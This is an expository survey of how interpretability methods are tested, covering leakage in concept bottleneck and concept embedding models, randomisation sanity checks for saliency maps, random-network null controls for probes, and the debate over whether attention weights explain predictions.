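Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately built a dataset in which the concept doesn't help predict the label. Its points form four groups on a plane. The concept is 0 for the two lower groups and 1 for the two upper ones, and each pair has one group with label 0 and one with label 1. Both labels are therefore equally likely whatever the concept's value, so the mutual information I(C; Y) is 0.

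To predict the concept, a model only needs a point's height. Suppose that it converts the height h to a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The centres of the groups then get these values:

| Height of centre | True concept | Label | Soft concept | Hard concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

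The second stage can learn that values near 0.12 and 0.73 mean label 0, and that values near 0.27 and 0.88 mean label 1. Lockhart and colleagues got 85.6% accuracy with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones. An accuracy of 85.6% on two equally common labels requires at least 0.41 bits of information about the label. The true concept contains no information about the label, so all of it leaked.

They also repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which a model says whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its only concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", but the researchers had removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so neither concept is ever present. The soft model still classified 67.3% of the digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50.5% for the hard model.

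Switching to hard concepts removes this kind of leakage, but it also discards useful uncertainty. In another of their datasets, the concept cannot be determined for any point with label 0, so uncertainty about it legitimately helps predict the label. The hard model scored 51.9% and the soft one 99.7%. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the difference by running the first stage many times with random parts switched off and averaging its yes-or-no answers, which gave 95.2%. On the dataset with the useless concept, accuracy stayed at chance under the same procedure. A drop in accuracy after switching to hard concepts is therefore not always caused by removing leakage.

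The drop in accuracy from soft to hard models can be small on more realistic data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared the two on bird photos and on two sets of everyday images, and the soft models were ahead by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Leakage through the exact probability values therefore can't explain much of the soft models' accuracy on these datasets.

### Leakage scores and concept embedding models

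Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures, even when they include concept accuracy. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two soft models on pictures of simple shapes. Both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model reached the highest label accuracy the concepts allow, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. That model's predicted concepts had all been on the right side of 0.5, but its second stage had come to rely on their exact values.

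They propose two scores. The concepts-task score for a concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the label. A score of 0 means that the model's number reveals no more about the label than the true concept does. The other score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more the model's concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy that models lost under full intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Both scores were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. Models leaked more if training put little weight on the concepts, if the list of concepts was incomplete, or if the second stage was too simple for the task.

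These results bear on a popular design, the concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in a paper subtitled "Beyond the accuracy-explainability trade-off". For each concept, the model computes a probability p and two vectors (lists of numbers), v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The second stage receives the mixture

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

A user sees only p, but the model computes both vectors from each image, and they can hold much more information than a yes or a no. Parisini and colleagues found that label accuracy rose with the amount of information about the label in these vectors, while concept accuracy had no such relationship with label accuracy. They also cite the original paper's experiment on bird photos, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts had almost no effect on accuracy. If accuracy barely changes when most of the readable content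 is removed, it is poor evidence that the model depends on that content.

Parisini and colleagues could not compute the full leakage score for these vectors because estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows. This meant they could not fairly subtract the value for a yes-or-no concept, so they measured the total information in the vectors instead of the excess.

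### Shuffled concepts and random concepts

The most direct placebo test for a concept bottleneck is to shuffle the concept annotations at random among the training images, retrain the model and compare its accuracy with the original's. The number of concepts and the frequency of each stay the same, but the label "red plumage" is now attached to an arbitrary set of birds. If the accuracy doesn't fall, it didn't depend on the concepts matching their names.

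The effect of shuffling the concepts depends on how the researcher does it. In the usual version of CUB, the bird dataset in most of these experiments, every species has its own fixed list of concepts. If the researcher swaps whole lists between species, so that cardinals get the list for crows, the concepts lose their meaning but each list still identifies one species. I(C; Y) is therefore unchanged, and a hard model with no leakage could in principle be as accurate as before. Shuffling the concepts between individual images removes both their meaning and their link to the species.

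Random concepts can work as well as meaningful ones if there are enough of them. Many recent models score each concept by the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the concept's name. Let v be the image vector, with d entries, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the k concept vectors, so that the concept scores are Tv. If k is at least d and the concept vectors point in sufficiently different directions, Tv determines v exactly. A linear second stage can then do anything a linear classifier could do with v itself, whatever the concepts mean. For ViT-B/32, d is 512, so a thousand random phrases would normally be enough. Such a model has no bottleneck unless its designers limit how many concepts the second stage may use, as some do.

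Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, hypothesise that a long list of concepts preserves information about the label even if the concepts are meaningless. They retrained three published concept bottleneck models with the short concept lists that human annotators had used. On bird photos, all three were less accurate than originally reported with lists of up to ten thousand concepts. This comparison can't settle the question, because a longer list may also contain more useful concepts. A test with equally many random phrases would separate the two explanations.

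They also found that a model can predict labels accurately while predicting concepts poorly. On pictures of simple shapes, one model had an F1 score for its labels (a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare classes) of 0.96 out of 1, but its average AUC for the concepts was 0.31, where guessing would give 0.5. An AUC that far below 0.5 suggests that the model scored many concepts higher when they were absent than when they were present. The second stage can use a backwards score as easily as a correct one, by giving it a negative weight, but the concept's name will mislead anyone who reads it.

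### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If nobody has annotated "scales", a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. Its designers must then accept poor accuracy or let other information through. Espinosa Zarlenga was also the first author of the concept embedding paper, so the argument is partly a defence of that work.

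Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the leaked part supplies what the concepts miss about the label, and the information about each concept stays in the component that a user changes when intervening. Training can encourage this by penalizing the errors the model makes when it receives all the true concepts.

The main experiment used bird photos with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A leaky model had those 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units that could encode any information.

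| | Leaky model | Model without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Correcting the leaky model's concepts improved its accuracy further. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, while two models without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5. By researchers' usual measures, the leaky model seems no less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most complaints about interpretability are unfalsifiable, because the people who make them don't say which measure of interpretability they expect leakage to lower.

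This is partly convincing. The experiment refutes the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. Critics should also name a measure, since many have said only that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable". The evidence is narrow, although it covers several other tasks. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on these models used CUB, and it lists noisy and missing annotations among the dataset's problems.

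But critics can make the complaint falsifiable by choosing simulatability as the measure. Suppose someone predicts the leaky model's outputs from its 22 concepts alone and is wrong on a fraction d of the images. If they gave the same predictions as answers to the original task, they would be right on at least 73.3% − d of the images. The model without leakage managed only 47.6% from the concepts. If that is about the best that the 22 concepts allow, d must be at least 25.7%. However skilled they are, people who see only the concepts will mispredict the leaky model on at least a quarter of the images. (A better second stage might get more than 47.6% from the same concepts, which would lower this figure.)

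In reply to a similar objection, Espinosa Zarlenga says that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the correct answer. Such a model computes its prediction only from its concept scores, so the scores and the weights fully determine the prediction, even when it is wrong. They can't explain why the bird really is a crow, but explaining the prediction doesn't require that.

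Comparing the weights doesn't remove the problem either, because the five largest can belong to named concepts while 500 smaller ones together determine the output in many of the cases. Someone choosing between these two models might still reasonably prefer the leaky one, since it is much more accurate and users can correct it through 22 named concepts. But its designers couldn't credit those concepts with the extra 26 points, which come from the unnamed units.

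## Sanity checks: does the explanation depend on the trained model?

Scrambling the concepts in a concept bottleneck model can lower its accuracy, but replacing a saliency map with random dots can't, because a program draws the map after the model has made its prediction. The model's accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against the map. Researchers instead use sanity checks, which damage the model rather than the map, to test whether the map depends on what the model learned.

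### Computing a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for each class. Let x be an image with pixels x₁ to x_d, and let S(x) be the score of the class it predicts. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its entry in the gradient of that score:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂x_d).

A program computes the gradient, which has one rate of change per pixel, by working backwards through the network from the output. For a toy model with two pixels and output S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, −0.5), so in a map of absolute values the first pixel is six times as bright as the second. Different weights would produce a different map.

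For deep networks these maps tend to look grainy, and several later methods give cleaner pictures. Suppose an accurate classifier labels a photo "junco", and a clean map outlines a small bird. A reader who already assumes that an accurate bird classifier must rely on birds will probably take the map as confirmation. The shortcut is to infer that the heatmap explains the model because it highlights the right object.

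*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses saliency maps as a case study of this kind of mistake. A striking picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful. Gradient methods emphasise edges, which also draw people's eyes, so the maps tend to match human experience even if they reflect nothing about the model. Researchers can also pick the most convincing examples to print, sometimes without meaning to.

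Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute, with a stated null outcome. For a saliency map, an obvious null outcome is getting the same map from a network that has learned nothing.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this outcome. They used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photos, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Their main experiment had four steps:

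1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3 this took 17 stages.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels by importance, and is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs of the maps' entries. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

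| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the formula above | Map changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Weights a late layer's activity by its effect on the score | Map changes (pass) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative values while working backwards | Map stays the same (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Map stays the same (fail) |
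| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel's value | Signs change, outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients as the image fades in, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Signs change, outline stays |

For the last two methods, the result can depend heavily on the measure. Their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the signs of the values were kept, but it stayed high if the signs were ignored. In the unsigned maps, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. Grad-CAM's result is also less clear than it appears in the table. By SSIM, its maps for photos stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed.

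In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until they predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The gradient maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation map for a 0 still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map could easily think the network had learned to recognise digits.

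They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. The two looked very similar for some methods, especially Guided Backpropagation.

A gradient map can show the edges in an image even if the network's filter weights are random. One example is a small network that slides one 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby positions where the result was positive. In a flat region, such as clear sky, all the nearby positions are alike, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the positions differ, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map.

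Multiplying the gradient by the input is another way for the input's shape to appear in an explanation. In these datasets, the background of a handwritten digit has the value 0, so gradient × input is 0 there whatever the weights are, and only the digit's pixels can be highlighted.

### Objections to the verdicts

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images confounded the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a random network's map highlights the digit, it matches the correct map for a trained network by coincidence, so the match is not evidence for or against the saliency method. Photos with a single centred object may have the same problem.

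Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they put two small photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used only the espresso as the label. They adapted a trained network to this task, reaching about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photos for a random one. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test and similar ones with digits. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that a carefully run check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

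Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but one clear example is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. However, if a trained network and a random one give nearly the same map of an ordinary photo, such as one of a junco, that map is hardly evidence about what the trained network learned, even if the method would work on a photo with a baboon in it.

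Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measures, because noisy maps score too well on them. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated random dots, σ_AB is about 0. If each has a variance of 0.04 and C is 0.0009, a usual value for pixels between 0 and 1, the factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. SSIM is then close to 0, which counts as an excellent result, although neither map contains any information about a model. Gradients of deep networks behave somewhat like noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to its graininess.

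Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because this leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photo, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to stay influential. If one group of nodes is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights make the stronger group's total contribution positive, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of outweighing it.

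Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then hardly change, so the randomisation check can penalise a faithful method. They noticed the problem because Guided Backpropagation, which fails the check, did better than the plain gradient in tests that blur the marked parts of an image and measure the effect on the class score.

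Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check. In one version, they randomised the network's layers from the bottom up and averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, which removed much of the graininess. This reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The gradient-based methods looked worse with less noise, as Binder and colleagues had predicted, but about nine tenths of the difference between methods remained.

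Their other version drops the similarity measures. It randomises the whole network and computes

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained,

where H is the entropy of the values in a map, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are widely spread. A positive result means that the map became more disordered when the network lost its training. A method that always produces random dots would score about 0, so noise no longer earns a good score. The test does assume that a random network should have a more disordered map.

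None of these critics disputes that an explanation should change when the model does. Binder and colleagues accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map, but reject it as a way of ranking the methods that pass. The order in which layers are randomised can't explain the whole result for Guided Backpropagation, because its maps still looked the same at the last stage, when no trained weights were left. So some popular methods do produce much the same map for a trained network and a random one on ordinary single-object images, as the original paper found, but this doesn't make them useless for every task.

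### What a pass leaves open

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Researchers sometimes treat it as more than a necessary condition. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports a similar result for another method and concludes only that the method is sensitive to the model's parameters, which is all the check can establish.

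It is easy to construct a wrong map that passes the sanity check. Taking the absolute values of a gradient map, scaling them from 0 to 1, and replacing each value m with 1 − m produces a map that marks the least important pixels as the most important. Reversing the pixel rankings in both the original map and the randomised one leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged, so the inverted method passes whenever the gradient does.

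*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured the gap between passing a sanity check and being right, using sparse autoencoders rather than saliency maps. Researchers often name an autoencoder's feature after a word that is unusually common where the feature is active. The study accepted a name if the word was more than four times as common there as elsewhere in the text. This test rejected all 16 meaningless features it was tried on, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

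The researchers then checked whether the names of real features were right about the model. They removed each of the most strongly associated features from the model's internal activity. If a feature is specifically involved in predicting "river", removing it should harm predictions of "river" more than predictions of other words. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5% of control features that were equally active but had other names. The names were therefore informative, but more than half of the features that passed the first test failed the second.

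Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the second test. The researchers also removed directions they had built to influence a particular word, and in the two larger configurations the test often missed the expected effect. In the two smaller configurations, it detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the named features. When the researchers switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The share of correct names is therefore uncertain, but rejecting every meaningless feature did not guarantee that the accepted names were right.

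The same study includes an extreme case from physics. A common test of a simplified description of a physical system is whether it can predict its own future. The researchers tried a description that turns every state into zero. Its prediction is always zero and always right, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems even though it contains no information about any of them.

### Comparing any finding with a random network

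In 2009, neuroscientists showed photos of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. When they analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and extends the randomisation check to any kind of finding.

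An analyst first chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits. For a saliency map, T could be the correlation between each pixel's marked importance and the measured effect of changing it. They compute T for the trained network, then repeat the entire analysis on B randomised networks with the same architecture. If k of these do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

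p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a language model represents the mood of film reviews. They fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the mood from the activity of one layer, and it is right on 74% of 1,000 reviews. Guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points, so 74% is about 15 standard errors above chance. But when the analyst randomises the network 20 times and fits a new probe each time, three of the 20 probes reach 74% or more. The p-value is (1 + 3)/(20 + 1), or 0.19, so the result gives little reason to think that training produced anything the probe detected.

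At another layer the probe reaches 81%, which no random network matches. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest possible with 20 random networks. This would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if the analyst had planned to test only that layer. If they tested 12 layers and reported the best, a standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, and they would need at least 239 random networks to meet it.

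*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on BERT, a language model, with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. Probes that predicted whether film reviews were favourable did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which words are common in favourable reviews. When the researchers tested for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

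The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia, a small language model. They kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, and randomised only the layers above. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers. Training those layers had therefore added some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

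An explanation can pass a comparison with random networks and still may not be the only one that fits. In an example from the same paper, two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An analyst who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the output, and could report A as the mechanism. Another analyst who switches off A could report B. Each explanation fits every input perfectly but leaves out half of the mechanism. The second analyst could discover the omission by forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The output would change to 1, which an explanation based on B alone can't predict.

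### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, researchers often test saliency maps against experts. CheXlocalize compared chest X-ray maps from seven saliency methods with the areas that radiologists had outlined. According to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a paper on diagnosing glaucoma, Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark.

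The radiologists marked where the disease was without knowing how the network had reached its answer, so agreement with their markings does not establish that Grad-CAM is the most faithful of the seven. *MedicalPatchNet*, which introduces a chest X-ray classifier, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, while a network may need only the parts of its border that distinguish a large heart from a normal one. In that case, a map that faithfully marked only those parts would score badly.

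Suppose a radiologist's outline covers 1,000 pixels and a faithful map marks 200 of them along the border. If we measure agreement as the area they share divided by the total area that either one covers, the map scores 200/1,000, or 20%. A program that ignores the network and shades the same heart-shaped region in every X-ray could score much higher. If it shades 800 pixels inside the outline and 200 outside, it scores 800/1,200, or 67%. Its map is the same for every network, so it would fail any randomisation check, yet it scores higher than the faithful map.

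The difference can be more serious if the network relies on something irrelevant. X-rays often carry a letter that shows which side of the body is which, and *MedicalPatchNet* describes a hypothetical case in which one method highlights these letters and another highlights bones. A radiologist looking for a fracture would find the bones more sensible. If the network relied on the letters, the map of the bones would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide a fault that a hospital needs to know about.

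Comparing maps with experts' judgments is useful once there is separate evidence that the maps are faithful. A map that falls outside the lungs then shows that the network relies on the wrong part of the scan. Without that evidence, either the network or the map could be wrong. Researchers who judge a map by its agreement with anatomy must assume that the network relies on the right anatomy. High accuracy doesn't justify that assumption, because a network can also be accurate by relying on the letters.

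## Faithfulness scores and the debate over attention

A randomisation check can show that a heatmap doesn't depend on the model, but it can't show that a heatmap marks what the model used. To test that, researchers usually remove the marked words or pixels and measure how much the output changes. Several of these tests come from a dispute over attention, a component of neural networks that gives each word of the input a weight. Because the weights are part of the model's calculation, people can easily assume that they explain its output.

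### Attention in translation

Early neural translation systems squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the system return to the source sentence for every new word. A part of the network called the encoder first gives each source word j its own list of numbers, the hidden state hⱼ. Before writing output word i, the system computes a relevance score eᵢⱼ for each source word and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

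αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / [exp(eᵢ₁) + … + exp(eᵢₙ)].

It then chooses the next word with the help of the weighted average

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₙhₙ.

The weights αᵢⱼ are the attention weights. On English to French, the system with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. An earlier design without attention scored 17.82. (The new system also read each sentence in both directions, so attention may not account for the whole gain.)

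Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the strong weights linked the words in reverse order, as a French speaker would expect. They called such plots an "intuitive way to inspect" how the words line up.

Attention had brought both a better score and a readable picture, and researchers soon added it to many other models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) list papers that credit attention with interpretability, and say that one of the two researchers had made the same claim in earlier work. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still calls the weights "a direct indication" of what a model finds most important, although it then describes the dispute. The shortcut is to infer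 that because a component improves performance, its visible values explain the output. The BLEU score shows that the system translates better with the weighted average, but not that a reader can tell from the weights which words an output depended on.

Attention plots can mislead even in translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares attention with the output of a standard program for matching words between languages, and reports that attention sometimes matches words in ways that agree with neither the program nor intuition. The translation system may still be working properly, because the hidden state of a word also holds information about its neighbours, so the system can get information about one word by putting weight on another.

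### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested attention on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model used a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads a text in both directions, so each word's hidden state can depend on every other word. They reasoned that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

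Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation like Spearman's. Average correlations between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. On film reviews the figure was 0.37, so the two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, that figure rose to about 0.65. They don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, but those two measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

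Then they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, a 1% probability that the review was positive. The results were different for finding diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words decide such cases.

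A small calculation shows how this can happen. In a two-class model like theirs, the output is

σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ),

where sⱼ is how strongly hidden state j alone pushes towards "positive", and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose that the encoder has spread the bad news through a three-word review, so that the values of s are −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Whatever the weights are, the total lies between −4.7 and −4.5, and the probability between 0.009 and 0.011. The weights are a real part of the calculation, but they are no help in finding the word that made the review negative.

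The formula also shows that word j contributes αⱼsⱼ, but a plot of attention displays only αⱼ. Since αⱼ is never negative, the plot can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived exact formulas for several kinds of explanation of a one-layer attention model. They concluded that post-hoc methods, despite their limitations, can capture more than the attention weights do.

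### Erasing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. They set one hidden state's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

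Erasing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, which gives some support to attention as a measure of importance. But for 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed their main model's decision. They therefore ranked the items and erased them one after another, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. For every model with an encoder, ranking by gradients needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

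Attention did much better in models without an encoder, where each hidden state stands for a single word. There it was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. But those models were less accurate, as these figures for their single-layer attention models show:

| Dataset | Accuracy with a recurrent encoder | Accuracy without an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5% | 72.3% |
| IMDB | 49.1% | 45.4% |
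| Amazon | 56.6% | 50.2% |
| Yelp | 62.3% | 58.2% |

The encoder raised accuracy by three to six points but made the attention weights a worse guide to the decision, so the higher accuracy was not a sign that the weights were better explanations.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but thought their alternative weights were too easy to construct. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the model combines each review's words into one number, so many sets of weights can produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

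They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two news tasks the F1 score barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped those tasks as uninformative. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then made the original challenge harder. They trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while producing different attention weights, rather than adjusting the weights separately for each text. This limited how far the weights could move, and they concluded that the earlier method had considerably exaggerated the problem. Even so, on film reviews one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.693. Each set of weights may fairly describe its own model, but a reader who trusts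 a model's weights because the model is accurate would have to trust both sets, although they emphasise different words.

In their most favourable test for attention, they took weights from one model and imposed them on a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simple network's F1 score depended on where the weights came from:

| Source of the weights | F1 score |
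|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different weights | 0.700 |

The pattern was similar on two of the other three tasks, while on the fourth the imitator's weights did as well as the original's. So the weights from ordinary training aren't arbitrary, since they pick out words that are useful for the task and the alternatives mostly don't. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, because the F1 scores come from a different network.

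The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that in models with recurrent encoders, a plot of attention is weak evidence about why the model gave a particular answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights still contain information about which words matter, and that finding other weights for a single text doesn't refute this. They also advised caution to anyone looking for one faithful account of a model in its attention.

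### Weights that carry a message

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, identified another problem. The later layers of a network receive the hidden states after the attention weights have scaled them, so they can respond to the pattern of weights as well as to the words. For example, a network could put all its weight on the first word of every positive review and on the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then classify each review by the position of the weighted word, whatever that word was.

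To see whether this happens, they added the same four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every film review. The network computed its weights from the whole review, but it could place them only on these tokens and the review's first five words. Tokens that are the same in every review can't help to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so they should get little weight. But in one version of the network, they got 68% of the weight in positive reviews, nearly all of it on A, and 94% in negative reviews, nearly all of it on B, C and D. The weights on these tokens encoded the network's answer, much like leakage in concept bottleneck models.

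The experiment strongly rewarded cheating, since the first five words of a review seldom settle whether it is positive. It shows that attention can behave this way, but gives little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary models. Bai and colleagues also found ways to reduce the effect. In one, they trained the later layers with random attention weights, froze those layers, and then trained the attention. This prevented the later layers from learning a code, and the share of attention weight on the four tokens fell to 7% in positive reviews and 21% in negative ones.

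Researchers still find a gap between what current language models attend to and what information they use. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the models were most likely to use the word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they avoided it. The paper describes attention weights as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

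### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers can turn the idea of erasure into a score for any explanation that highlights parts of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such scores for text. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and p the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

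sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

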